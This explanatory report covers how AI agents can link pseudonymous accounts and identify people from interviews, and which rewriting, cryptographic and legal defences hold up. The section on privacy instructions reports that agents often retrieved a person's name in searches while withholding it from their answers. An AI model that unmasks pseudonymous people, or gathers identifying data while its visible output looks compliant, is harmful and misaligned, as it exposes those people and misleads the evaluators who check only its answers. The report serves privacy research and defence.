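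Removing facts doesn't hide style either. Ma and colleagues also tried RUPTA, a language model method for anonymising text, on the Reddit accounts in their study. With 16 posts, LUAR still put the right user in its top eight at least 98% of the time, so RUPTA offered almost no protection against linking the two accounts.

### AgentDoxx

Researchers can't confirm their matches in Anthropic's interviews, so Wen and Li built AgentDoxx, a collection of synthetic interviews whose subjects they knew. They took 822 people from a Reddit question-and-answer forum who had linked to pages about themselves. A language model collected facts from those pages, and another wrote an eight-question interview about AI at work for each person. The interviews contained about 31% of the facts explicitly and another 22% as hints. Volunteers who tried to tell 50 of the synthetic interviews from real ones were right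 49% of the time, no better than chance.

Wen and Li tested 15 combinations of model, reasoning effort and web search settings. Models with search could make up to ten searches per interview, and the researchers removed search results from the original Reddit forum. The best five combinations named the right person in 47% to 48% of interviews. Two of the five used models whose weights anyone can download, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash.

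Search improved both precision and recall in all four models that Wen and Li tested with and without it. It mainly helped Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash confirm more names. Without search, these two models expressed high confidence much less often, but were still right over 93% of the time when they did. DeepSeek-V4 Flash became overconfident without search, and the precision of its most confident guesses fell from 99% to 55%.

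The models identified the person 91% of the time once a page with the right name appeared in the search results, but even the most successful configuration found such a page for only 53% of the interviews. Sometimes, though, a model could supply the name without search. In about half of its successes, Kimi K3 included the name in a query before or during the round of searches that first returned it. When Wen and Li repeated those cases without search, the model still got 81% of them right. Removing search therefore gives little protection to people whom the model can already identify from memory.

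To test defences, Wen and Li took 143 interviews that at least one configuration had solved, and ran 12 configurations on each. The table shows how often they named the right person:

| Defence | Share of text changed | Average of 12 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Masking names | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Masking names and paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.0% |
| Deleting passages that attackers used | 2.64% | 35.1% | 54.5% |
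| Planting false details | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |
| Telling the model to protect privacy | – | 21.6% | 7.0% |

After the researchers masked names, at least one configuration still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews, and Kimi K3 alone reached that rate. The software had few names to mask, because people revealed their identities through ordinary phrases about a job, a project and when it took place. A small model trained on records of the attacks was better at finding these phrases. Deleting the passages it marked cut average accuracy to 35.1%.

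The false details are the best test so far of Ottenheimer's advice to lie. For each interview, a language model was given the list of true facts and replaced those it found with plausible false ones. This cut average accuracy by more than half, but at least one configuration still found the person in 99 of the 143 interviews. The model sometimes missed a passage that repeated the true fact, and several of the reasoning models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors. This is another reason for Ines to keep any lie consistent. The people in AgentDoxx have public pages about themselves, and the defence may work better for people who don't.

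### Why a model that withholds a name may already have it

Privacy instructions had the largest average effect, but the effect varied greatly between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning effort never named the right person. Gemini 3.7 Flash still named the right person half the time, and Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy rose from 43% to 48%.

An agent usually has to search before it can tell whom a description fits. It turns the details into queries and reads the resulting pages, one of which may contain the name, before it writes its answer. An instruction not to identify anyone may stop the agent from writing the name, but the agent may already have found it by then. If the model recognises the person from its training, it has the name before it searches.

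The 12 configurations made 1,716 attempts under these instructions and withheld the name in 989. In 37% of those 989, the name had appeared in the search results. In 58%, the answer still described the person, sometimes by field of work and employer. The instructions reduced searching somewhat, as the right name appeared in the results of 44% of all attempts, compared with 77% without them. But Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview still retrieved the right name in 62% of interviews, although it never gave a correct name in its answers.

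A company that checks only its model's answers would count all of these as successes, even though the names may remain in its search records. Wen and Li therefore argue that evaluators should check what an agent retrieves as well as what it writes. Ideally, an agent would recognise the purpose of a search early and stop.

These instructions are most useful when the user isn't trying to identify anyone, as when Ines's manager asks an agent to compare a staff rota with an anonymous survey. They offer less protection against someone who runs a downloaded model, because that person chooses its instructions.

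### What rewriting costs the writer

Ines's regular readers recognise her partly by her voice, so a rewriter that hides it from a searcher also hides it from them. Arefin and Hammad (2026), in *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs*, had a language model paraphrase tweets by 250 users, with each user's earlier tweets as a guide. Two other models, acting as judges, preferred the paraphrase to the user's own tweet 49.7% of the time. When the researchers first removed personal details, cultural references and slang from the earlier tweets, the judges preferred the paraphrase only 13.0% of the time, although it kept the meaning in 94.8% of cases. A small study with human judges found the same pattern. These preferences don't show how hard the blander tweets would be to link, but they suggest that a paraphrase can lose much of a person's voice while keeping the meaning.

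Rewriting can also remove useful detail. In a sample of Ma and colleagues' Reddit rewrites, the average post length fell from 159 words to 107. A shorter, vaguer post may be good enough for someone who wants sympathy after a bad day, but Ines's beekeeping advice is much less useful without the local details that an anonymiser would remove.

Readers may also notice that a machine wrote the text. KiP sometimes split words, as in "griev ing". AURA's output was much more fluent, and people who compared its passages with the originals found the original easier to read only 9% of the time. But fluent prose can stand out on a forum where most people type quickly and make mistakes. If one account in 100 reads like a language model, a searcher who knows that Ines uses one can narrow 10,000 accounts to 100. Other users may also take her for a bot, and Reddit is asking suspicious accounts to prove that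 a human runs them.

Ines must also trust whoever does the rewriting. An online service receives her original words and can connect them to her IP address or payment details. If she uses it for both accounts, the service can link them with far more certainty than any stylometric program. Wang and colleagues consider this an unacceptable risk for a whistleblower whose opponent monitors internet traffic, and say that rewriting tools must work offline.

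Small models make it possible to rewrite text in private, at least for hiding style. Hiding facts well this way is harder, because AURA has an agent search the web to find out which details are identifying, and those searches send the clues Ines wants to hide to other companies' servers. Ma and colleagues' method can run on downloaded models, but it needs other people's rewritten posts for hers to blend in with, and somebody would have to collect those.

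## Can platforms enforce rules without linkable accounts?

Moderators object to measures that keep a user's accounts from being linked, on the practical ground that a ban does little to deter someone who can return unrecognized. This objection rests on two assumptions. The first is that people behave better when they can't easily abandon a name. The second is that a platform can keep people to one name only if it knows who they are, or at least which accounts belong together. Researchers have tested the first assumption in South Korea, the United States and Germany, and cryptographers have been looking for ways to do without that knowledge since the 1980s.

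### South Korea's real-name law

From July 2007, South Korean law required the country's busiest websites to check the identity of everyone who posted on them. Users could still write under pseudonyms, because sites didn't have to display their real names. The law covered about 35 sites at first, and 153 in 2009 after the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 users a day.

Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, counted the posts that contained any of 34 swear words on two discussion forums. One forum showed pseudonyms, while the other, run by a newspaper, showed real names whatever the law required. They compared the 60 days before the law with the 60 days after it, and then did the same around a date in July 2006, when nothing had changed:

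| Posts with a swear word | 60 days before | 60 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymous forum, 2007 | 5.2% | 3.7% |
| Pseudonymous forum, 2006 | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| Real-name forum, 2007 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Real-name forum, 2006 | 6.9% | 5.2% |

Swearing on the pseudonymous forum fell by more than a quarter, although it had risen at the same time of year in 2006. Swearing on the real-name forum barely changed, as expected, since its users were already posting under their names. After the law, the real-name forum had more swearing than the pseudonymous one. This gives no sign that public names work better than names known only to the site, but it doesn't prove that public names are useless, because the two forums had different users.

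It isn't clear that the identity check caused the fall. Most large Korean sites already checked people's national registration numbers at sign-up, so existing members had nothing new to do. They may have reacted to news about the law, or to the threat of up to three years in prison for online libel. The results for frequent posters also conflict. Among people who posted more than 15 times a month, the share of posts with swear words fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. But when Cho and Kim followed individuals who had sworn before the law, they found that occasional posters became less likely to swear again and frequent posters became more likely to. The improvement among frequent posters may therefore reflect a change in who was posting.

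A study by the Korea Communications Commission, the regulator that enforced the law, found that malicious comments had fallen by only 0.9% (cited in Poynter, 2012). On 23 August 2012 the country's Constitutional Court unanimously struck the law down. *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2 etc* (Constitutional Court of Korea, 2023), an English translation of the judgment, notes that the regulator's own research showed no significant drop in insults or defamation. Users had moved to foreign sites and to social networks, which the law didn't cover. Sites had to keep identity records until six months after a post came down, and possibly forever if it stayed up, and those records could leak. The judges added that investigators could often trace an offender through an IP address anyway.

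But Choi reports in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System* that the court later allowed identity checks on message boards run by public institutions.

### Lasting names and real names

The American news site Huffington Post changed how easily users could replace their names, and later which names other readers saw, whereas South Korea's law changed what sites knew about their users. Until December 2013, Huffington Post commenters could choose any name and switch whenever they liked, and many ran several accounts. The site then made new users confirm their accounts through Facebook, but they could still display a pseudonym. In June 2014 it moved its comments to Facebook's own system, which showed people's Facebook names.

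For *Deliberation and Identity Rules* (2020), Moore, Fredheim and colleagues collected 45 million comments from the three periods. They scored each comment for "cognitive complexity", using a formula that adds and subtracts ten standardised word counts. Long words and words such as "because" and "perhaps" raise the score, while negations and words such as "absolutely" lower it. Earlier research had found that the score tends to be higher when speakers justify their opinions better.

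The average score was highest in the middle period, when users had lasting pseudonyms. To check whether this was only because trolls had left, Moore and colleagues looked separately at 47,657 people who commented both before and after the first change. Their scores also rose, by 0.24. For comparison, an earlier study of debates in the Swiss parliament found a gap of 0.32 between speakers from government and opposition parties. Scores fell again after the move to Facebook names.

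The second result is weaker evidence about real names than it seems. Moore and colleagues could follow only 8,805 people through that change, all of whom had already been using their Facebook picture on the Huffington Post. Many had probably been showing their Facebook name too, so they had little left to reveal. But their audience had changed, because their Facebook friends could now also see their comments. Moore and colleagues suggest that people argue less carefully among friends than with strangers who disagree.

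The first result fits the case for lasting pseudonyms better, but it has no comparison site, and the Huffington Post may have changed its moderation at the same time. The score also doesn't measure politeness, since a complex insult can score well and "I'm so sorry, that's awful" would score poorly.

The German study *Digital Social Norm Enforcement* (Rost, Stahel and Frey, 2016) measured aggression in 532,197 comments on 1,612 petitions on the site openPetition. Signers had to give a name and address but could hide their name from the public, as 29% of commenters did. The study counted swear words, insults and expressions of disgust from a list of 1,481 terms. Commenters who showed their names were slightly more aggressive than those who hid them, even on the same petition.

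The difference was only about 2% on their scale. It was concentrated in heated debates, petitions linked to a scandal, and comments that used words about fairness. Rost and colleagues think that people who attack a politician or company in public often believe they are defending a moral rule, and therefore want others to know who they are. That explanation wouldn't apply to someone who posts a former partner's address. Commenters also chose whether to show their names, so the study doesn't show what would happen if a site forced everyone to.

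These studies give some support to making names hard to replace, but very little to displaying real names publicly. They don't show whether a platform has to know who its users are, because none of them tested a site that could ban people permanently without being able to identify them. The Korean sites knew who their users were, Facebook held the accounts behind the Huffington Post's pseudonyms, and the petition organisers had names and addresses.

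### A different name for each organisation

The cryptographer David Chaum (1985) proposed the basis for such a site in *Security Without Identification*. He worried that shops, banks and governments would use the same identifying numbers to join their records into dossiers. He suggested that people use a different "digital pseudonym" with each organisation. Someone might use one pseudonym once to buy a book and keep another for years at a bank.

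Each pseudonym is the public key in a pair of keys. Ines keeps the private key on her device and gives the public key to the organisation. Her device signs each message with the private key, and the organisation can use the public key to check the signature but not to forge it. The organisation therefore knows that the same person has returned, even if it doesn't know who she is.

Chaum wrote that organisations could limit people to one pseudonym each and hold them accountable for abuse. This requires someone to notice when a person asks for a second pseudonym. *Re: Pseudonyms and Reputations* (1994), a post from the cypherpunks mailing list, quotes the programmer Hal Finney describing an agency that could do this by recognising people it had seen before. The agency would sign one pseudonym per person for each forum, without seeing the pseudonym.

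Friedman and Resnick later used the same idea, known as a blind signature, for their "once-in-a-lifetime identifiers." They compare it to putting a letter in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper. The agency signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. In practice, multiplying by a random number serves as the envelope. In an example with small numbers, everyone divides each result by 33 and keeps only the remainder. The agency publishes the number 3 for checking signatures and uses a secret number, 7, to make them.

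1. Ines chooses 5 as her pseudonym and 2 as her random number. She sends the agency 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7.
2. The agency checks who she is and that she has no pseudonym for this forum. It then signs what she sent by computing 7⁷, which leaves 28.
3. Ines divides 28 by her random number and gets 14, which is the agency's signature on her pseudonym.
4. She shows the forum 5 and 14. The forum computes 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5, so it knows that the agency signed this pseudonym.

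The agency has seen only 7 and 28, and the forum only 5 and 14. A different pseudonym with a different random number could also have produced the 7, so the agency couldn't work out which pseudonym it had signed, even with the fastest computer. Timing could still give Ines away. If she is the only person who asks for a signature on Tuesday and a new name appears on the forum that evening, the agency can guess that it is hers. Friedman and Resnick therefore advise waiting a random time before using a new identifier.

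In their model, these identifiers remove the need to treat newcomers badly. A forum can still admit people who don't use one, but those who do are making a credible promise not to come back under another name, so members can trust them from the start.

### One secret, many names

It would be tedious to visit an agency for every new site. A simpler design gives Ines one long random secret, and her device computes a pseudonym from the secret and the name of the site:

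pseudonym = F(secret, site name)

F is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. It always gives the same result for the same inputs. It might give 7F3A for the beekeeping forum and C91E for the debt forum, although real results would be much longer. Nobody without the secret can tell that the two results are related.

Ines could cheat by inventing a new secret, so she also has to send a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that lets the forum check a claim without learning anything else. The proof shows that an issuer has certified her secret and that this secret produced 7F3A. Lysyanskaya et al. describe a related system, in which a user registers once and then opens accounts with many organisations under unlinkable pseudonyms that all depend on one master key.

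The secret must be random. If a government used each citizen's registration number instead, a forum could run all the numbers through F, see which one gave 7F3A, and identify Ines in minutes.

### How a ban would work

Suppose the beekeeping forum bans 7F3A because Ines repeatedly loses her temper about pesticides. She returns with a new phone, a new email address and a different internet connection. When the forum asks for her pseudonym again, her device can only produce 7F3A. She can't get another secret because the issuer has a record that she already has one, and she can't send a false pseudonym because the proof would fail.

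| | What it knows | What it can't work out from the credential |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Ines has a credential | Which sites she uses |
| Beekeeping forum | 7F3A broke the rules and may not post | Who 7F3A is, or what accounts she has elsewhere |
| Debt forum | C91E is a valid member | That the beekeeping forum banned her |

The forum has enforced a permanent ban without learning her name, address or phone number. But the ban depends on the issuer giving each person only one credential. If the forum accepts credentials from three issuers, a banned user may be able to return twice, using credentials from the other two. She could also claim to have lost her credential and ask for a replacement with a new secret. Chaum suggested that people keep encrypted backups, which they could open with the help of trustees to restore the old secret instead.

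A ban applies only to the site that issued it, so a man banned from one forum for harassment starts with a clean record on the next. That protects people from a single blacklist covering the whole internet, but it does little to protect a woman he follows from site to site.

### Changing names under a permanent ban

As described so far, this scheme would make things worse for Ines, an honest user who changes accounts. It keeps her beekeeping account separate from her debt account, but it gives her one beekeeping name for life, with the long history she was trying to avoid.

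A forum can fix this by adding the year to the formula:

pseudonym = F(secret, site name, year)

Each January, everybody gets a new pseudonym that neither outsiders nor the forum can connect to the old one. On its own, this would end every ban in January. The forum could prevent that by requiring returning members to prove that none of their earlier pseudonyms is on the ban list. Ines's device can compute all her old pseudonyms, so it can prove this without revealing any of them, while a banned user's device can't produce a valid proof. The simplest version needs a separate check for every entry on the list, so it becomes slow on a site with millions of bans.

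This lets a site recognise banned users without connecting everybody else's accounts. It doesn't restore Ines's reputation, though, and other members may treat her as a newcomer every January. The forum could issue another credential showing that its holder has been a member in good standing for at least a year. The credential has to be vague, because one showing that she had answered more than 500 questions about mites would nearly identify her if only three members had done so.

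### Personhood credentials

These ideas now have another use, because one operator can use AI to run thousands of accounts that write like people. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), a paper with contributors from OpenAI, Microsoft, Oxford and MIT, proposes credentials that let people prove to a website that they are human without revealing who they are. An issuer gives each person only one credential, and the holder appears on each site under a different pseudonym that can't be linked to the others. Governments or other institutions could issue the credentials, with or without biometrics.

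A personhood credential can't prove that a person is typing. Ines could let an AI agent post for her, but only from one account per site. Someone who wanted 1,000 accounts on one site would need to borrow, buy or steal 1,000 people's credentials, and would lose one with every ban.

In 2026 the working systems still fall short of the full proposal. World ID comes closest. It scans people's irises to stop them from registering twice, and gives each app a different identifier for the same person. European Union law requires member states to offer digital identity wallets that support pseudonyms by the end of 2026. But these pseudonyms won't keep banned users out unless each person is limited to one per site. The passkeys that Reddit has considered for its human checks have the same problem, because someone with two devices can make two passkeys.

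Critics worry first about exclusion. South Korea's law excluded people without anyone intending it. Most sites checked identity through credit agencies, which used national registration numbers, so foreigners and Koreans abroad who had no number couldn't post. A personhood credential could similarly shut out refugees without papers or people who refuse an iris scan. People without credentials lose less if a forum treats them as newcomers than if it turns them away.

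Issuers would also gain a good deal of power. An issuer that can't see where Ines posts could still refuse her a credential or cancel it, which would keep her off every site that requires one. A government might do this to a dissident. Having several issuers reduces this danger but gives banned users more chances to get a new credential. Volunteers could also hand out credentials at gatherings held everywhere at the same hour, since nobody can attend two at once. People who are ill or live far away would struggle to take part.

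Coercion is harder to prevent. The formula that makes Ines's pseudonyms unlinkable to strangers lets anyone who has her secret compute them all. A former partner who forced her to unlock her device could enter the name of each forum he suspected she used and see which account was hers, including one she had opened years earlier. Ordinary throwaway accounts don't have this weakness, because she can forget the password and leave nothing to find. Designers can lock the secret inside a chip that never reveals it, but someone who makes her use the device can still get her pseudonyms from it. Poor people might also sell their credentials to spammers and later find that many sites have banned them.

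### Wikipedia's temporary accounts

Wikipedia already enforces its rules on people who change names regularly, using much simpler technology. It has always let most people edit without registering, and it used to publish their IP addresses in place of usernames. Anyone could see roughly where these editors were and look up other edits from the same address.

Temporary accounts, which reached the English Wikipedia in November 2025, replace the editor's IP address with an automatically generated name. A cookie, a small file in the editor's browser, keeps that name attached to later edits for up to 90 days. Once the cookie expires or the editor clears it, the next edit creates a new temporary account, so ordinary readers can follow a run of edits for three months at most. Administrators and some other experienced volunteers can still see the IP addresses behind recent edits, so they can look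 for a vandal who has cleared the cookie.

Unlike the cryptographic schemes, this approach doesn't protect editors from the site itself, and a vandal who changes both cookie and connection can evade enforcement. But it shows that a very large site can moderate people whose public names expire if a limited group can connect their accounts for a limited time. Such a system is much easier to build than one in which nobody can connect accounts.

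### What a credential can't hide

All these schemes protect the information people give when they register or log in. Chaum proved that his pseudonyms would stay unlinkable even if every organisation conspired and tapped every communication line, but his proof doesn't cover what people write under them. If 7F3A and C91E both mention late shifts at an animal clinic and a brother's wedding in May, a language model can connect them without breaking the cryptography.

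Moderators use the same clues. On Wikipedia, editors who suspect someone of running sockpuppets present evidence to an administrator, who may also consult technical logs. In *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, Raszewski and De Kock (2025) tried to automate part of this work. They collected records of 23,610 investigations and trained a model on the short notes that editors write to explain their changes. For each new case, the model learned from one account's notes, then classified other notes as coming from the same person's other accounts or from innocent editors.

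These notes contain so little text that a model trained on only one case does poorly. Raszewski and De Kock therefore first trained their model on about 12,000 other cases, so that it learned to adapt quickly to a new writer. This raised precision from 60% to 69%, while recall stayed at about 70%.

Those figures are for single edits, not accounts, and about a third of the edits in the test came from sockpuppets. The model wrongly flagged roughly one in six of the rest. If only one edit in 100 came from a sockpuppet and the error rates stayed the same, about 4% of the flagged edits would be from sockpuppets. Moderators can do better by combining many edits from one account, but Raszewski and De Kock conclude that the model can't replace human investigators. They suggest using it to add evidence to an open case or to prompt a person to start one.

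They also warn that the model could expose people who have good reasons for a second account, such as editors who work on politically dangerous articles. The model indicates only whether two sets of notes seem to come from the same person. A moderator still has to judge whether that person was evading a ban or honestly changing accounts.

A site that wants to protect people like Ines can therefore limit when it looks for links between accounts. It could compare new accounts only with banned ones, and only after a complaint, then delete the results if they show nothing wrong. This would stop the site from building a list of everybody's old and new accounts, which an employee could misuse or a court could demand. Moderators would also wrongly suspect fewer newcomers of evading a ban. But while posts are public, anyone else can run the same comparison without these limits.

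## What can limits on data access and the law prevent?

Anyone who wants to link Ines's accounts first has to get her posts. A site can make that harder, and a law can restrict who may collect posts, link them or demand the records behind them. Neither measure depends on Ines being careful about what she writes.

### Making posts harder to collect

A site can limit how many pages each visitor loads, close the interface through which programs fetch posts, show posts only to people who log in, or ban bulk copying in its terms of use. These measures mainly obstruct people who want to copy the whole site. Suppose a forum allows each account 1,000 requests a day, and reading one user's history takes five. A former partner who already suspects a particular account would need only those five requests. Copying 89,000 histories, the number in Lermen and colleagues' LinkedIn test, would take 445 days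 with one account, or about four and a half days with 100.

| Measure | Somebody reading one account | Somebody copying the whole site | Government with a subpoena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | No effect | Slows them, unless they use many accounts | No effect |
| Closed interface | No effect | Makes them copy web pages instead | No effect |
| Login wall | Makes them register | Helps the site to detect and ban them | Leaves more records to demand |
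| Ban on bulk copying | No effect | Deters those who fear a lawsuit | No effect |

A login wall also strengthens a site's legal position. People who log in have usually accepted the site's terms, so the site can more easily sue them for breach of contract. In 2022 a US appeals court held, in hiQ v. LinkedIn, that copying public pages probably doesn't break the federal hacking law. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Meta's terms didn't prohibit the data company Bright Data from copying public pages while logged out.

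None of this retrieves posts that other people have already copied. Reddit cut off Pushshift's general access in 2023, but files of the posts it had collected still circulate. Platforms also sell access, as Reddit did when it licensed its posts to Google and OpenAI in 2024. Such a licence can forbid linking accounts, but Ines can't check whether the buyer complies. A late restriction can still help someone who rotates accounts, because a searcher needs text from both accounts to link them. If an archive holds only Ines's old account, and her new one is on a site that is hard to copy, the searcher may have nothing to match it with.

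Lermen and colleagues point out that withholding data is generally the only effective defence researchers have found for structured records such as the Netflix ratings. A forum can't withhold its posts entirely, because people come to read them.

A login wall limits what strangers can see of Ines, but it may let the platform learn more about her. On an open site, she can read about bankruptcy or a frightening diagnosis without an account. If she has to log in, as Reddit plans to require for much of its site, the platform can record what she reads as well as what she posts, including subjects she would never mention in public. Anyone who can compel the platform to hand over its records may see this too.

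### American law on scattered facts

The US Supreme Court recognised practical obscurity in 1989, in Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee. Journalists had asked the FBI for its summary of the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. Much of the information was already in public files at courthouses and police stations, but the Court allowed the FBI to withhold the summary because a compiled record threatens privacy in a way that scattered files don't. The decision interpreted the Freedom of Information Act, so it limits only what federal agencies must release and doesn't stop anyone else from compiling the same record.

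The mosaic theory applies similar reasoning to the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. It holds that watching someone for long enough can amount to a search even if no single observation would. In 2010 an appeals court relied on the theory in ruling against police who had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for four weeks. The Supreme Court upheld the result in United States v. Jones (2012) on the narrower ground that the police had physically intruded on the car, though five justices expressed concern about long-term tracking. In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's phone location records.

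The theory seems to fit Ines's ten years of harmless remarks. But those cases concerned movements that people hadn't chosen to publish, and a court might well decide that she gave up this protection by posting in public.

### The right to speak anonymously

In 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets in Ohio against a proposed school tax. She had signed some of them only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and the state fined her $100 under a law that required a name on election literature. In McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995), the Supreme Court struck down the law and held that the First Amendment protects an author's decision to remain anonymous.

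This protection isn't absolute. Suppose that a pesticide company wants to sue Ines for libel and asks a court to make the forum identify her. Under the test from Dendrite v. Doe, a New Jersey case from 2001, the company must:

1. try to notify her, and give her time to respond
2. identify the exact statements it objects to
3. show that it has a valid legal claim, with evidence for each part of it
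4. persuade the judge that the strength of its case and its need for her name outweigh her right to anonymity.

In Doe v. Cahill (2005), Delaware's highest court kept the requirement to notify the writer but dropped the separate weighing in the last step. Instead, it required the plaintiff to present enough evidence to justify a trial, except on facts the plaintiff can't know without the writer's name. Courts elsewhere have used versions of both tests.

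These tests control access to the forum's records, so they were most useful when those records were the only practical way to find a name. If the company can pay a few dollars for an AI agent to identify Ines from her posts, it doesn't have to show a judge that she libelled anyone.

Prosecutors have to meet a lower standard when they use a grand jury, a panel that decides whether to bring criminal charges. Under United States v. R. Enterprises (1991), a judge should reject a relevance challenge if there is any reasonable possibility that the material will help the investigation. In 2017 Glassdoor, a site for anonymous reviews of employers, asked an appeals court to apply a stricter First Amendment test before making it identify its reviewers. The court refused because it saw no evidence that the investigation was in bad faith.

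Few people try to quash a grand jury subpoena. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE’s Tactics* quotes Bonnie Greenberg, a federal prosecutor for 37 years, who remembered only one person trying, and the judge ruled against them.

### Demands for names in 2025 and 2026

US authorities have recently used agency subpoenas and grand juries to seek information about critics of immigration enforcement. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, can issue some subpoenas without a judge's approval. Whittaker reports that it has issued more than 185,000 of these since January 2025, though that total covers far more than social media.

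The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, keeps a list of DHS demands to technology companies. As of August 2026, the list had 13 individually dated demands. DHS withdrew eight of them, though prosecutors replaced two of those with grand jury subpoenas. Companies handed over data in three cases, and the other two had no final outcome. Some of the targets were already known by name, such as an international student who had attended a protest.

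Most of the withdrawals followed a court challenge or an objection from the company. Each withdrawal protects one user, but DHS can still try again. When DHS dropped its demand for a retired Philadelphia man's Google records in February 2026, his lawyers wrote in the ACLU's *Notice of Dismissal* (2026) that he had no assurance that DHS wouldn't investigate him or make other demands. In a complaint against DHS, EFF (2026) alleges that the department repeatedly withdraws subpoenas before a court can rule on whether they are legal.

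The list probably makes resistance look more successful than it usually is, because most demands become public only when a user goes to court or a company reports them. T-Mobile disclosed data about a journalist and others on the day it received the demand. According to The Next Web's *A grand jury is trying to force Reddit to unmask a user*, Reddit received 1,179 law enforcement requests of all kinds worldwide in the first half of 2025 and disclosed data in 82% of cases.

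Users may also have little time to respond. EFF (2026) describes a case in which Meta privately questioned a summons but told the users it would comply unless they went to court within ten days. They did so with the ACLU's help, and ICE eventually withdrew the summons. Someone who has switched accounts could easily miss such a deadline, because the warning might go to an email address she abandoned with the old account.

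DHS used a summons to try to identify a Reddit user over a comment about an immigration officer in Minnesota. The user's lawyers say that ICE withdrew the summons almost as soon as they challenged it (CLDC, *DHS Withdraws Summons in Resounding Win for First Amendment Rights*). A grand jury subpoena followed, and The Intercept (2026) reported that it gave Reddit until 14 April to provide a wide range of personal data. The user challenged that too, and the case was on appeal in late October, according to Trujillo's *Court Should Curb Abuse of Grand Jury Subpoenas Targeting Social Media Users* (2026). Reddit reports better results overall, saying that prosecutors withdrew or stopped pursuing all four grand jury subpoenas about ICE that it resisted in the first half of 2026.

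Four users filed a class action on 16 November to challenge the whole investigation instead of a single subpoena. They argue that the government began it in bad faith, to gather intelligence on dissenters, and want a preliminary injunction to halt it. The ACLU says the initial filings indicate 35 grand jury subpoenas in what the government calls "Investigation 18". When the ACLU announced the case on 27 November, the court hadn't decided whether to grant the injunction.

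### When a pseudonym is personal data in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that people are reasonably likely to use to identify them, considering the cost, time and available technology. Ines's posts can therefore be personal data even though her name isn't on them. Pseudonymisation has a narrower meaning in the GDPR than in ordinary speech. An organisation pseudonymises data by processing them so that nobody can attribute them to a person without extra information, which it keeps separately.

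A 2025 case, EDPS v SRB, concerned an organisation that passed on such data. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names, without telling the writers beforehand. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, found that this broke the rules.

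In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that an opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it, so the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) didn't have to examine its content or effects to show this. The Court also held that pseudonymised data aren't personal data for everyone in every case, because a recipient may have no way to identify the person. But the Single Resolution Board's (SRB's) duty to inform people depended on what the SRB itself could do when it collected the comments, so it applied whether or not the recipient, Deloitte, could identify anybody. The Court sent the case back to a lower court. The case note *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB* calls the Court's approach "relative" because whether pseudonymised data are personal depends on who holds them.

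Suppose Ines's forum, which has her email address, sends her comments to an advertising company under a code number. The comments are personal data for the forum, and it has to tell her about the transfer. The company could argue that they aren't personal data for it, because it can't tell who wrote them. That argument gets weaker as it becomes easier to link comments to their authors, so the definition of personal data should come to cover more pseudonymous writing without any change in the law.

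Guidance on this is unfinished. The European Data Protection Board, a body of national regulators, published draft guidelines on pseudonymisation in January 2025. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported in early 2026 that the board was still finalising them. The board then drafted its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Chatzitheodorou explains in *It's all 'relative'* that this draft also takes the relative approach, so the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. The consultation closed on 30 October 2026.

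The EU is considering changes to the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus, which would have narrowed the definition of personal data. By February 2026 the member states were ready to drop that change. Business Federations from the D9+ countries (2026) protested that dropping it would undermine the effort to simplify the rules, while the digital rights network EDRi welcomed the decision in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

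The states then looked for a compromise. A September draft left the general definition alone but exempted pseudonymised data held by an organisation that can't identify the person (Tar, 2026, *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*). The position they agreed in October keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The European Parliament still had to settle its own position before final negotiations could start, so the old definition remained in force.

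### Removing a name from search results

European law has also restored some practical obscurity directly. In 2010 Mario Costeja González complained that a Google search for his name returned newspaper notices from 1998 about the forced sale of his property to pay debts. In 2014 the EU Court of Justice ruled that Google could be required to remove such links from searches for a person's name, even if the newspaper could lawfully keep the pages online. It reasoned that such a search gives anyone a structured overview of a person's life that would otherwise be very difficult to put together. The public's interest in the information can still outweigh the person's privacy, especially if the person has a role in public life.

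Delisting could help Ines if someone published a page connecting her legal name to her pseudonym. She could ask Google to stop showing the page to people in Europe who search for her name. But the page would stay up, and an agent could still find it by searching for her clinic or her pseudonym. Delisting also wouldn't stop a model from inferring the link from separate pages.

### Who the rules reach

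| Rule | Private person with a chatbot | Company | Data broker | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US practical obscurity | No | No | No | Only when an agency releases records |
| Mosaic theory | No | No | No | Yes for some tracking; doubtful for public posts |
| US right to anonymous speech | Only if they ask a court for a name | Only if it asks a court for a name | Only if it asks a court for a name | Yes, but weakly for grand juries |
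| GDPR | Not for purely personal use | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| EU delisting | No | Search engines only | No | No |

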